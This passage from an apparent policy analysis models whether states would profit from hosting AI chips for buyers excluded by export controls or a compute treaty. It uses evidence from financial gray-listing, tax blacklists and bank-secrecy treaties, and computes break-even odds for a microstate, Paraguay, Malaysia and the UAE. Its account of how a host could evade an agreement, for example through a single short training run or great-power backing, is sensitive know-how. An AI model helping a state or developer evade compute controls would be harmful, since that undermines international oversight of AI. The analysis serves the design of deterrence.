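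Being blacklisted could even attract business. One of Balakina's co-authors argued on Oxford Law Blogs (2016) that a blacklist can show customers who want secrecy where to find it. An AI compute haven might benefit in the same way, since a public list would show excluded buyers which countries might host them. The benefit would probably be small for gigawatt-scale sites, because a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips can find the few possible hosts without a list.

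### Why the results differ

Countries are placed on the gray list because their financial rules are weak, and weak rules may deter investors even without a list, so the effect of the listing itself is hard to isolate. Comparing each country with itself over time reduces this problem, but a government that is losing control of its banks may lose investors and be listed in the same year.

Investors also anticipate listings. The FATF discusses its inspectors' report at least 27 weeks after their visit, and a country that does badly usually has a year to improve before it is listed. Kida and Paetzold found that money began leaving countries several quarters before the announcement. A study that compares only the months just before and after a listing will miss these earlier outflows. Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital inflows fell by 1.6 percent when they dated the event from the first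 public announcement, slightly more than when they dated it from the formal listing. Annual data, which Balakina and colleagues used, can also hide a fall that reverses within a year.

Timing may explain part of the gap between the two lasso estimates. Twenty-three countries joined or rejoined the gray list in February 2010 alone, when capital flows had not yet settled after the financial crisis. Kida and Paetzold adjusted for the crisis and for each calendar year, but Lagarda and Verastegui adjusted for every quarter, which removes more of any worldwide shock. The different mix of countries is a less likely explanation, since Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate for developing countries was only 2.5 percent. It therefore seems more plausible that gray-listing reduces capital inflows by 1 to 3 percent of quarterly GDP than by 7.6 percent.

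The cost also depends on how strong the penalties are. The gray list works mostly through banks, which fear fines if they handle criminal money. A bank that lends to an AI data center has no such fear unless its own government makes that lending an offense. A list of AI havens with no penalties attached might cost the listed countries less than the gray list does. A treaty could impose much harsher penalties, but there is little evidence about their effects. Iran and North Korea are poor test cases because both face sanctions for other reasons.

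### Who paid for the European Union's tax list

On 5 December 2017 the European Union published its first blacklist of tax havens, naming 17 countries. At first these countries suffered mostly bad publicity, but the EU later restricted the use of its development and investment funds in listed countries.

Companies with subsidiaries in those countries lost about $56 billion of market value in total, according to an event study of 13,149 listed companies. The study compared how share prices moved over five trading days with how they would normally have moved given the wider market. Shares of the 2,031 companies with a subsidiary in at least one of the 17 countries did 0.56 percentage points worse than those of other companies, or 0.34 points worse than those of similar companies from the same country. Retailers and companies that paid unusually little tax lost more, which suggests that investors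 feared boycotts and audits.

Shareholders bore this loss. The listed states lost money only if companies later moved business elsewhere, and companies don't seem to have moved much. Collin's *The Impact of Tax Blacklisting* found no clear effect on offshore wealth or shifted profits, and only limited improvements in tax rules four years after the process began. Critics had complained that the EU left the best-known havens off the list because those havens promised reforms.

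A list of AI havens might likewise hurt tenants more than hosts. If a developer worth $500 billion lost 0.56 percent of its value, its shareholders would lose $2.8 billion. That is nearly as much as a 33 percent premium on a whole 1 GW site would cost the developer in a year. Such a loss would strongly deter a publicly traded company, but it would matter less to a state-owned developer or one whose investors already expect it to break the rules.

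### Turning lost inflows into lost income

A fall in capital inflows is not an equal fall in national income. When a foreigner lends a country $100 million, the country has more to invest but also owes $100 million. If the loan never arrives, the country loses only what the investment would have earned beyond the payments to the lender, along with any extra wages and taxes. A rough formula is

*yearly income loss = f × (Y ÷ 4) × n × u × g*

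where *f* is the fall in inflows as a share of quarterly GDP, *Y* is annual GDP and *n* is the number of quarters the fall lasts. The share of the missing money that residents don't replace is *u*, and *g* is the yearly income the country would have kept from each dollar. The table applies this to a state with an annual GDP of $40 billion.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in inflows (*f*) | 1.4% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
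| Quarters it lasts (*n*) | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Missing capital | $0.56bn | $1.84bn | $6.08bn |
| Share not replaced (*u*) | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Income lost per dollar (*g*) | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| **Income loss a year** | **$8m** | **$83m** | **$608m** |
| Share of GDP | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

The values of *f* come from Lagarda and Verastegui in the first two cases and from Kida and Paetzold in the third. The low value of *u* reflects Kida and Paetzold's finding that residents sent less money abroad. Lagarda and Verastegui found the opposite over the whole period around a listing, so the high case assumes no replacement. The values of *n* and *g* are assumptions. Eight quarters at 7.6 percent is probably too pessimistic, because inflows rebounded quickly in Kida and Paetzold's data.

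The loss continues after the country leaves the list. Lagarda and Verastegui found that delisting reversed only 40 to 70 percent of the initial drop, perhaps because banks are slow to reopen accounts they have closed. Until the country replaces the investments it missed, it also goes without the income they would have produced.

The formula can understate the first-year damage from a sudden fall. In the high case, the fall is $3.04 billion in one year. If the state has no reserves and its economy shrinks by 30 cents for every dollar lost, the economy shrinks by $912 million that year. A state with a large sovereign fund could cover the gap and avoid most of that contraction, although other governments might freeze part of the fund.

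The losses in the table are smaller for smaller economies. A state with a tenth of the GDP would lose between $0.8 million and $61 million a year but would earn the same rent from a data center. The losses are also smaller for states that use little foreign money. In Lagarda and Verastegui's data, capital inflows fell by 2.5 percent in the half of countries most open to foreign capital and by 1.9 percent in the other half. Even the less open half includes countries that borrow a lot abroad, so an isolated state would probably lose much less.

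These figures exclude both the trade restrictions described above and the disruption of the data-center industry itself, which CIMB's estimate for Malaysia measures.

### The cost of idle chips

If a listing only stops new shipments, the chips already in the country keep working. If it also stops spare parts and repairs, the chips that fail each year stay idle. The 1 GW site in the earlier example has 350,000 Blackwell chips, which earn $9.2 billion a year at $3 an hour each. At the 3 percent failure rate assumed earlier, 10,500 of them would be out of use after a year.

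If 3 percent of chips failed each year, technicians could keep the loss close to 3 percent by moving working chips out of broken servers. If they couldn't, one failed chip might stop all eight in its server. The chance that all eight survive the year is 0.97 to the eighth power, or 78 percent, so about 22 percent of the chips would be out of use by the end of the year.

| Chips idle | Yearly loss if a state fund owns the chips | Yearly loss to the state if a foreign tenant owns them |
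|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $0.26bn | Up to $6m |
| 22 percent | $1.8bn | Up to $45m |
| All | $8.5bn | Up to $207m |

The middle column is the lost rent minus the electricity saved. The right column reduces the state's take in the middle case by the share of chips that are idle. This overstates the loss if the tenant keeps paying fixed fees. The last row could apply if the operator lost its foreign staff and software support, or if its customers left.

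Scarcity could offset part of the loss, because excluded buyers may pay more for the chips that still work, as buyers in China did for old A100 servers. But the owner can't replace the chips when they wear out, which leaves the building empty. An empty $7 billion building costs its owner about $0.9 billion a year, at the 13 percent annual rate used earlier to recover construction costs.

Withholding spare parts would do little to stop a single training run. At the same failure rate, less than 1 percent of the chips would fail within 100 days. Even if each failure stopped a whole server, more than 93 percent of the servers would still be working at the end of that period.

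## How closing one haven changes the income of the others

When a penalty leads one host to turn away excluded buyers, those buyers look for another host. The remaining hosts can then charge more, so a penalty large enough to stop the first host may not stop the next.

### A model with two tax havens

*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad 2010, final version 2012) models a large country that wants to stop its residents from hiding money in two havens. Some of the money never leaves home. Some would go only to one particular haven, perhaps because of its language or location, and the rest goes to whichever haven charges less. The large country sets its tax rate, and then each haven sets a fee, which can't exceed the tax its customers save.

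While both havens are open, each can either charge its loyal customers the full tax rate or cut its fee to win the money that moves freely. Either haven would undercut any fee it could predict, so both keep their fees unpredictable within a range. Their average incomes are

*larger haven = a × r*

*smaller haven = a × r × (b + m)/(a + m)*

where *r* is what the full tax rate would raise on all the money, *a* and *b* are the shares loyal to the larger and the smaller haven, and *m* is the share that moves freely. A haven with no competitor charges the full tax rate and earns its own loyal share plus *m*, times *r*.

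Suppose *r* is $10 billion, *a* is 10 percent, *b* is 5 percent and *m* is 25 percent.

| Havens open | Larger haven's income | Smaller haven's income |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $1.0bn | $0.86bn |
| Only the larger | $3.5bn | None |
| Only the smaller | None | $3.0bn |

The country can pay the havens to close. If it pays only when both accept, neither can hope to become the only haven left, and $1.86 billion is enough to close both. If it pays them one after the other, the second haven has no competitor by then and demands much more. The total is $4.0 billion if the country starts with the larger haven and $4.36 billion if it starts with the smaller. Elsayyad and Konrad therefore advise a country that has to pay havens one at a time to start with the strongest. Rich countries had mostly signed their recent agreements with smaller havens.

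The country would recover only $4.0 billion in tax by closing both havens, so buying them out one after the other is never worthwhile. If other taxes damage the economy enough that a dollar of revenue is worth $1.60 to the government, it would pay at most $2.7 billion. Closing only the larger haven is worse than doing nothing, because the country gains $1 billion in tax but pays that haven the same amount, while its residents pay the smaller haven $2.1 billion more in fees.

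### Three hosts with a fixed number of chips

A tax haven can take in all the money that another loses, but a data center has a limited number of chips. Suppose three hosts have 100,000 chips each. Excluded buyers would pay a premium of $1 per chip-hour if all 300,000 chips were available to them, $2 if 200,000 were, and $3 if 100,000 were. A host that turns these buyers away can still rent to lawful customers, so it gives up only the premium.

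| Hosts still serving excluded buyers | Premium per chip-hour | Extra income per host, a year | Extra income of all hosts, a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | $1 | $0.88bn | $2.63bn |
| Two | $2 | $1.75bn | $3.50bn |
| One | $3 | $2.63bn | $2.63bn |

A joint offer to all three would have to match their present income of $2.63 billion a year. Paying them one at a time would cost twice as much, $5.26 billion, even if the first two didn't hold out to earn more by being last. The order of payment doesn't change the total, even for hosts of different sizes, as long as every host keeps all its chips in use and the premium rises linearly.

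Partial closure is more useful here than in the tax model, because each host that closes removes a third of the chips available for forbidden work. This helps if the rule is meant to limit the total amount of such work, but a single host with 10,000 chips could defeat a rule meant to prevent even one forbidden training run.

Penalties, like payments, offset less of a host's gain as other hosts close. A state that collects a tenth of the premium gains $88 million a year when there are three hosts and $263 million when it is the only one left. By the middle estimate, a listing would cost a $40 billion economy $83 million a year, which would offset almost all of the gain with three hosts but less than a third of it with one.

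### What happened to bank deposits

The closest real test began in April 2009, when the G20 governments threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, although almost a third of that year's treaties were with other havens. A treaty let a tax authority ask about a named person it already had reason to suspect.

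Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, studied how depositors reacted when their home country signed a treaty with a haven. They used quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements, covering late 2003 to mid-2011, on the deposits that residents of each country held in each of 13 havens. They compared country-haven pairs that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that didn't. Their statistical model accounted for lasting differences between pairs and for worldwide changes in each quarter.

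A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11 percent. Companies own perhaps half of these deposits and had no reason to react, so tax evaders may have withdrawn about 22 percent of theirs.

Most of this money apparently went to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 percent in every haven that had no treaty with it, but had no measurable effect on their deposits in havens that did. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, and rich countries that signed more treaties did not bring more money home. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the agreed standard and lost 15 percent of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60 percent.

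Two checks support the link to the treaties. Havens had not been losing deposits unusually fast from the countries they later signed with, and deposits between banks, which the treaties didn't affect, showed no similar change.

The evidence that money moved to other havens is weaker than the evidence that it left. When Johannesen and Zucman also adjusted for all year-to-year changes in each depositor's country and each haven, they still found a modest effect of treaties but could no longer detect the shift to other havens. Almost a quarter of haven deposits were registered to other havens, often through shell companies that hide the real owner. The study measured deposits, not fees, so it supports the claim that customers move to the remaining havens but doesn't show that those havens charged more.

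### Server prices after the 2026 crackdown

The price of a B300 server in China rose, as the model predicts, from 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 22 million a year later. This is at least evidence about charges. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* reports that the price rose sharply in spring after the US prosecution of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro disrupted smuggling. Dealers who still had servers could charge more.

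But demand was rising at the same time. Three Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models had grown as much as six- or sevenfold between December and March. Wholesale rents for data-center space in Hong Kong rose 90 percent between January and August, mostly because of Chinese tenants, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI boom sends Hong Kong data centre prices soaring*. Those rents cover space and power, so a shortage of smuggled chips can't directly explain the increase.

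Other causes probably added to the rise. The United States and China had both approved sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but none had shipped by April because they disagreed about the conditions. The server's US price also rose. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a dealer in Shenzhen also sells Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians. Chinese companies may therefore be competing with other excluded buyers for the same stock.

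The November rule had opposite effects inside and outside China. Stan reports that within days, sellers offered thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centers with Chinese customers. The 7 percent fall in the rental index outside China also fits a sudden surplus. The rule applied worldwide, so no foreign host could openly take over the lost customers and raise its rents. A better test of how closing one haven affects the others would be a host that kept its Chinese customers while its neighbors gave theirs up, but nobody appears to have published rents for such a case.

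Substitutes also limit what the last supplier can charge. In April, some of China's largest technology companies were trying to get chips from Huawei, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*. Chinese developers still depend heavily on Nvidia to train their main models, so a remaining host could probably charge most for training.

### Why compute moves more slowly than deposits

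Depositors can move money in a day, but most of the change in deposits came at least two quarters after a treaty was signed, probably because treaties usually took three to five quarters to enter into force. A compute buyer shut out of one haven has to find a building with spare power and chips.

New chips can arrive quickly. Those that Datasection ordered for Osaka in July 2025 reached Japan in August, according to ServerNews. Power takes much longer, as Malaysia's wait of almost three years for a grid connection shows. Companies that found Singapore too expensive expanded into neighboring Johor, but Malaysia then slowed new construction because electricity and water were running short, according to Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia's Move to Slow Data Centre Growth*.

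When an excluded buyer leaves a data center, the chips usually stay, unlike a depositor's money, which leaves a haven with the depositor. The Free Press Journal's *US AI Chip Curbs Cloud Asia-Pacific Data Centre Boom* reports that the rating agency Fitch expects chip operators to offer their capacity to other customers at a discount. The remaining havens therefore gain customers but no chips, and can only raise their prices until they build more capacity.

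The other havens may be unable to build more. In November, Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro not to ship servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia, according to three people cited in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The halt may be temporary, but it shows that one company can stop several countries from expanding at once, whereas no bank-secrecy haven depended on a single supplier in this way.

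Lenders can also refuse a new host. Bankers stopped about $500 million of credit for Aolani, a Singapore company that planned to serve ByteDance. The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* reports that a lender to a project in Japan for another Chinese company sought legal advice about the rule, although the rule didn't single out Japan. Even before November, lenders had begun asking for larger upfront payments and termination fees when the customer was Chinese. Closing one haven can therefore make the others look like the next targets and raise their borrowing costs, which works against the model's prediction.

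A host that has already received and paid for its chips is in a much stronger position. New competitors can't easily enter, so it could keep a high premium for longer than a bank haven could. But its chips wear out. In the three-host example, the last host could expect $13.1 billion in premiums over five years from a set of new chips, but only $5.3 billion once they were three years old. A coalition that can block new shipments could therefore wait for the price of a buyout to fall, although the host could still run forbidden work in the meantime.

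### Closing every haven at once

Johannesen and Zucman see their results as support for Elsayyad and Konrad's proposal of a single agreement with all havens. The US rule of November 2026 comes close to this for AI chips, and it required no payments because the United States controls so much of the supply. A treaty would be harder to apply to hosts that already have enough chips, because it would need their consent or a penalty that outweighs the premium.

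A joint offer works only if the hosts believe the coalition will pay nobody unless all of them accept. The hosts might also all refuse because each expects the others to refuse, and use their refusal to demand more money. Elsayyad and Konrad suggest a small payment to any haven that accepts while another refuses, which would give each haven a reason to accept even if it expects others to refuse.

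For compute, hosts may find the threat to pay nobody hard to believe. If two of the three hosts in the example accept, paying them would remove two-thirds of the chips available for forbidden work, so a worried coalition would be tempted to pay. The third host can foresee this and refuse, hoping to be the only one left.

Counting signatures can also mislead, because havens could meet part of the G20's demand for 12 treaties by signing with one another. An agreement on compute should instead measure how much of the world's chip capacity its inspectors can reach.

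### Paying states before they build

A state that hasn't built anything should accept a smaller payment than one with a running site. Suppose a state fund would earn $876 million a year in premiums if it had 100,000 chips and excluded buyers to rent them, but has only a 20 percent chance of getting both. A payment of about $175 million a year would match its expected gain.

Paying ten such states early would cost $1.75 billion a year. If two of them would have succeeded, matching the income of those two later would cost the same amount. Paying early saves money only if the coalition can tell which states would succeed, or if waiting would leave so few hosts that the premium rises. Either way, paying early prevents forbidden work that would otherwise happen before the coalition paid.

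Payments also give other states a reason to threaten to host excluded buyers. A government can sign a memorandum with a developer or publish a permissive draft law at almost no cost. If 30 states with no realistic prospect of hosting these buyers obtained the same payment as the first ten, the total would rise to $7 billion a year. Elsayyad and Konrad's model can't capture this because it fixes the number of havens at two.

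No government appears to have paid a state to stay out of this business, so the size of the problem is unknown. Antigua and Barbuda's request for European money to help replace its passport income shows that governments do ask for compensation when they give up such a business, but not that they start one in order to be paid.

Offering states access to chips instead of money, as the United States did in the Gulf, would reduce the incentive to bluff. Permission to buy 100,000 chips is valuable to a state that could really host excluded buyers but of little use to one without spare power or capital. The coalition would also have to offer the same terms to states that made no threats, or other states would learn to make threats before negotiating.

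## Whether hosting pays: a calculation for four kinds of state

A government with spare power can supply a lawful tenant or an excluded buyer. Hosting the excluded buyer pays if

*t × (E − C) > p × (L × d + A)*

- *E* is the state's yearly income from hosting excluded buyers.
- *C* is its yearly income if a compliant tenant uses the same power and land.
- *t* is how many years the state collects the difference before penalties end the business.
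- *p* is the chance that other governments list the state because of these tenants.
- *L* is the national income it loses each year after a listing, and *d* is how many years that loss lasts.
- *A* is the value of the assets that a listing leaves idle.

The break-even probability is *t × (E − C)* divided by *(L × d + A)*. Hosting pays if the real chance of a listing is lower than this. A result above 100 percent means hosting pays even if a listing is certain. A host that reaches the end of *t* without a listing can repeat the calculation. The rule leaves out interest and any harm from the AI systems themselves.

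### Why the compliant tenant matters most

In the earlier middle case, a 1 GW site earns the state $207 million a year whoever the tenant is. Suppose excluded buyers pay 8 percent more than the ordinary rent of $3 per chip-hour and the state collects a tenth of that premium. This adds $74 million a year, for a total of $281 million. The state's gain from being a haven is only the $74 million if it could have had a lawful tenant, and the full $281 million if it couldn't.

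Lawful tenants were easy to find for most of 2026. Rents for Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips have more than doubled since January, according to data relayed in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Landlords have benefited too. CNA's *Applied Digital signs $5.4 billion AI data center lease with hyperscaler* reported that the American company leased 150 MW to a large cloud company in November for $5.4 billion over 18 years, and 210 MW in June for about $5.2 billion over 15 years. These leases work out to $2.0 million and $1.65 million per megawatt per year, compared with the $1.33 million that Megaspeed agreed to pay YTL in Malaysia. Sites in the United States usually cost more to rent, but the comparison does not suggest that a landlord needs a controversial tenant to get a good price.

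The best evidence comes from Bridge Data Centres, a landlord owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. It removed such a tenant, Megaspeed, from its Malaysian sites, and in February 2026 it told lenders that Zenlayer, a cloud company based in Los Angeles, had taken all 68.4 MW set aside for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). In September OpenAI signed a multi-year deal, at an undisclosed price, for computing capacity from two other Malaysian data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed Firmus signs deal with OpenAI for Malaysia data centre capacity*.

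Excluded buyers don't seem to pay much more than these tenants. Shanghai Metals Market's *[SMM Computing Power Midday Review] A100 monthly rental prices catch up* lists an offer of H200 servers in northwest China at 132,000 yuan a month each, or about $3.40 per chip-hour. The older H100 rented for close to $3 in August, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). The H200 has more memory, so it ought to cost more anyway. But the Chinese offer was for five years, and long contracts usually have lower hourly rates, so excluded buyers may still be paying some premium.

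Lawful demand could also weaken. Applied Digital's shares fell by almost 18 percent in one day in November, and even after the new lease they were worth about half as much as a year earlier, according to International Business Times Australia's *Applied Digital Stock Surges 26%*. Investors worry about how much the industry borrows. If AI companies ran out of money to rent data centers, *C* would fall and more states would have a reason to consider excluded buyers, though those buyers might be short of money too.

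### Four states compared

The next table uses the same assumptions for each state unless otherwise noted. The premium is 8 to 33 percent of a $3 rent, the state collects a tenth of the premium, and penalties begin after two years. The loss from a listing lasts four years, the time Laos spent on the financial gray list, and the site stands empty for two years.

Financial penalties alone cost 0.2 percent of GDP a year, the middle estimate from the earlier calculation based on gray-listing. Trade restrictions add 0.8 percent, assuming the state sells goods worth 20 percent of its GDP to the countries that list it, loses a tenth of those sales, and would have kept 40 percent of that lost revenue as income.

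| | Microstate, 10 MW | Paraguay, 1 GW | Malaysia, 0.7 GW | UAE, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $1bn (assumed) | $50bn (assumed) | $586bn | $550bn (assumed) |
| Yearly government budget | $0.3bn (assumed) | $10bn (assumed) | $112bn | $24.5bn (federal only) |
| Yearly gain over a compliant tenant | $0.7m–3.1m | $74m–307m | $52m–215m | $210m–876m |
| Yearly loss, financial penalties only | $2m | $100m | $1.2bn | $1.1bn |
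| Yearly loss, with trade restrictions | $10m | $500m | $5.9bn | $5.5bn |
| Idle assets | $4m | $650m | $290m | $3.3bn |
| **Break-even, financial penalties only** | **12–51%** | **14–59%** | **2–9%** | **5–23%** |
| **Break-even, with trade restrictions** | **3–14%** | **6–23%** | **0.4–2%** | **2–7%** |

The premium depends on the number of chips and the loss grows with the size of the economy, so a small economy with a large site has the most reason to take the risk. But none of the four would gain if a listing were certain. A listing is nearly certain for a government that openly refuses to join an agreement and hosts a gigawatt of chips, since other states can see the site from space. It might be much less likely for a government that secretly fails to enforce the rules at a 10 MW site.

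### A microstate with 10 MW

A 10 MW site holds about 3,500 chips. The state's share of the premium is at most $3.1 million a year, or 1 percent of the assumed budget. If the government owned the chips, it could collect the whole premium, up to $31 million a year, but buying them would cost about $190 million, almost two-thirds of its annual budget.

The table probably understates losses for the many very small states that depend partly on finance. When Malta faced gray-listing in 2021, The Shift News' *Malta’s foreign capital inflow could drop* (2021) used Kida and Paetzold's estimate to suggest that the country could lose almost €250 million of capital inflows. If that fall lasted eight quarters and the other middle assumptions held, Malta would lose about €90 million of income a year, roughly 30 times the largest gain the table shows for a 10 MW site. A microstate that depends on fishing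 or foreign aid has less to lose from checks by banks, but an aid donor could cut its payments.

### Paraguay with 1 GW

Paraguay has already agreed to power a lawful AI data center. On 22 October 2026, the state power company, ANDE, signed a 15-year contract to supply 286 MW to Kuntur, a local company linked to the American firm Araico, from April 2029 at an initial price of $48.91 per megawatt-hour. ANDE's president, Miguel Báez, expects about $10 million a month from the finished site and says Brazil would otherwise buy the power for $12 per megawatt-hour, according to ABC Color's *ANDE recibiría unos US$ 10 millones mensuales* (2026).

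The difference of $36.91 is worth about $93 million a year at full use, or $323 million for 1 GW. The table uses the $323 million instead of the general figure of $207 million. Paraguay can therefore gain more by switching from exports to a lawful tenant than by switching from that tenant to excluded buyers, even if those buyers pay a third more.

The contract price will also rise. ABC Color's *Tarifa de la ANDE para centros de IA subirá como mínimo 2,5%* (2026) reports that ANDE will raise it each July from 2028 in line with two American price indices, by at least 2.5 percent and with no upper limit. After 14 such increases the price would be at least $69. Every two years ANDE can raise it further if its generating costs have risen. A haven would have trouble getting a similar commitment from a buyer that may have to leave at any time.

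Other lawful customers are interested. ABC Color's *ANDE crea por resolución tarifa para centros de IA y fija requisitos* (2026) reports that ANDE has received inquiries for about 6,000 MW, though Báez says some aren't very serious. Applicants must show audited accounts, a binding contract with a "world-class" client, and proof that their money has a lawful origin. Many excluded buyers would struggle to meet these conditions, so Paraguay would have to weaken its rules to host them.

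A 1 GW site could use power that now goes to cryptocurrency miners. An Araico executive quoted in ABC Color's *Araico pagaría a la ANDE US$ 45 MWh* (2026) says that ANDE sells miners 1,300 MW and that these sales will end in December 2027. But ANDE can cut 95 percent of a miner's supply for up to 300 hours a year, and an AI company might not accept such cuts.

The state may also be able to earn more lawfully. ANDE's engineers estimate that awarding the power competitively would bring in another $98 million a year, according to ABC Color's *ANDE-Araico* (2026). That is more than the state's share of an 8 percent premium on 1 GW, and a competitive award carries no risk of a listing.

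### Malaysia

Malaysia's 2027 budget is RM459.8 billion ($112.5 billion), with expected revenue of RM380.8 billion, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia unveils tax relief measures, wider income reforms* (2026). The government expects a deficit of 3.3 percent of GDP, according to Malaysiakini's *经济增长料介于4.2至5.2%，财政赤字收窄至3.3%* (2026). These figures imply a GDP of about RM2.4 trillion, or $586 billion.

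The case assumes that excluded Chinese companies would fill 0.7 GW, the high estimate of their current share. This is generous, since Malaysia's data centers together drew an average of only 0.71 GW in 2025, according to CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027*. Even so, the gain is at most 0.2 percent of the budget. According to Malaysiakini's *Budget 2027 Visualised* (2026), Malaysia expects to spend RM40 billion on fuel subsidies in 2026, more than 45 times the largest gain in the table.

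The break-even of 0.4 to 9 percent is much lower than the earlier figure of one in six to one in three for defying the November rule. The earlier calculation counted the rent and utility payments that Chinese tenants bring to the whole country, compared one year of income with one year of losses, and assumed that operators could refill at most half of the space. Bridge's experience suggests that refilling space was easier than that in early 2026, but the November rule has since put much more capacity on the market at once.

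### The UAE

In the UAE case, a state-owned company holds 100,000 chips and collects the entire premium, so the gain is larger than Paraguay's, even though Paraguay hosts more than three times as many chips. Even the top figure of $876 million would be 3.6 percent of the 2027 federal budget of 90.1 billion dirhams (Khaleej Times, *UAE approves Dh90.1 billion budget for 2027*, 2026). Federal spending is also a small part of the country's public finances. Dubai alone plans to spend 302.7 billion dirhams over 2026–2028, which is more per year than the federal government (Khaleej Times, *UAE approves budget of over Dh290 billion for 2027 to 2029*, 2026).

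The company also risks its chips, which would still be worth about $3.3 billion after two of their five years. With only financial penalties, the break-even would rise to between 10 and 40 percent if the chips kept working after a listing. But the UAE has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States. If a listing also cost it $10 billion of that, the break-even for a 33 percent premium would fall from 23 to 10 percent, with the chips idle and no trade restrictions.

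### A state already under heavy sanctions

A state that most banks and exporters already avoid would lose almost nothing from another listing. It probably has no lawful AI tenants to lose either, so *L* and *C* are both close to zero and nearly all the income from hosting is a gain. Under the decision rule, it should accept any tenant that asks.

But it would have trouble getting the chips. In December, B300s sold for about $375,000 each on China's grey market. At that price, the 3,500 chips for a 10 MW site would cost $1.3 billion. An owner who has to recover 24 percent of that price each year needs $10.27 per chip-hour before paying for electricity or the building, while ordinary B300 rents were $7.19 per chip-hour in November. Few customers would pay that much to train a model in a country where they might lose it.

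A sanctioned state could therefore become a haven mainly if a tenant brought its own chips or a friendly country with a chip industry supplied them. In the second case, the supplier would decide who could use the site.

### Assumptions that could reverse the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the Paraguay case, starting from a premium of 33 percent with both financial penalties and trade restrictions.

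| Change | Break-even chance of a listing |
|---|---|
| No change | 23% |
| Premium of 8 percent | 6% |
| Premium of 100 percent | 70% |
| State collects half of the premium | Over 100% |
| State owns the chips, and a listing leaves them idle | 44% |
| State owns the chips, and they keep working | Over 100% |
| Penalties arrive after 90 days | 3% |
| Penalties arrive after four years | 46% |
| No lawful tenant is available | 63% |
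| Financial penalties only | 59% |
| No lawful tenant, and financial penalties only | Over 100% |

The state's share of the premium matters as much as its size. A state that collects half would profit even if it were certain to be listed, but competition between possible hosts makes such a large share unlikely. Owning the chips has a similar effect, but 350,000 of them would cost $19 billion, almost twice the assumed budget.

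A country may lack lawful tenants because the United States refuses it chip licenses, in which case it also can't easily supply excluded buyers. The danger is a state that has working chips but has lost its lawful customers, which could happen if AI investment slumps after a building boom.

The delay before penalties is hard to predict. Megaspeed emerged in 2023, and its alleged role in supplying China became public in October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China* and *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. The United States didn't blacklist it until November 2026. But its landlord, Bridge, had dropped it nine months earlier, while seeking about $6 billion to expand in Thailand and at least $5 billion in loans for Malaysia. US banks then tightened their loan terms for Bridge's Malaysian business.

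Another landlord, DayOne, contacted its lenders a day after the blacklisting. It promised to end its 18 MW contract with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary within 90 days, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*. DayOne also wants to sell shares in the United States. Landlords that need outside money may therefore act well before governments do, which shortens *t*. A state that has paid for its own site faces less of this pressure.

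### One training run that ends before the penalties

A buyer that needs only one training run can pay a single fee and leave. The state then compares that fee with *p × (L × d + A)*, and its income no longer depends on how long penalties take to arrive.

Something similar may already have happened on a small scale. In 2025 Malaysia investigated an allegation that Chinese engineers had rented more than 300 servers with Nvidia chips in the country to train AI, according to TechNave's *Malaysia investigates Nvidia-powered AI Servers used by China*. If each server held eight chips as fast as an H100, the servers could have reached 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in about five days. No such limit was in force, and the rental may have been lawful.

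Suppose the microstate rents out its 3,500 chips for 100 days, or 8.4 million chip-hours. In the earlier example, a barred developer would pay at most $2.39 per chip-hour above the ordinary price if it had a useful lawful alternative, and about $12.80 if it had none. For the whole rental, the maximum premium is $20 million or $107 million. The state might bargain for half of this in advance.

| Duration of the loss after a listing | Break-even with a $10m fee | Break-even with a $54m fee |
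|---|---|---|
| Eight months | 93% | Over 100% |
| Four years | 23% | Over 100% |
| Ten years | 10% | 52% |

These figures include trade restrictions. Qatar spent eight months on the gray list. A state that hosts one run, apologizes and quickly leaves the list could therefore nearly break even with the smaller fee, even if it were almost certain to be listed. With the larger fee, it would make a clear profit. To deter a single run, penalties have to last long after the run ends, even if the state has changed its policy.

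The short run is mainly a problem for agreements with strict limits, because a 10 MW site would need more than five years to reach 10^27 FLOP. The state might also face worse than a listing for the run, since the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows members to destroy a data center. The buyer and the state would also have to trust each other, because the state could cancel after taking the fee and the buyer could keep running past the agreed time.

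### Alliances and private payments

The rule counts national income, but a government may care more about its allies. Paraguay is one of the few countries that recognize Taiwan. The two have a memorandum on data centers that would start at 10 MW, add 100 MW and eventually reach 1,000 MW, according to ABC Color's *Ley de energías renovables* (2026). If the project went ahead, hosting Chinese developers would put at risk both Paraguay's relationship with Taiwan and a possible lawful tenant for the full 1,000 MW.

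An alliance could strengthen another state's case for hosting. A great power that wanted forbidden work done outside its own borders could offer weapons, loans or protection from sanctions. In the Paraguay case, outside support worth $500 million a year would raise the break-even from 23 to 61 percent. That power might also prevent a listing or persuade some countries to ignore it.

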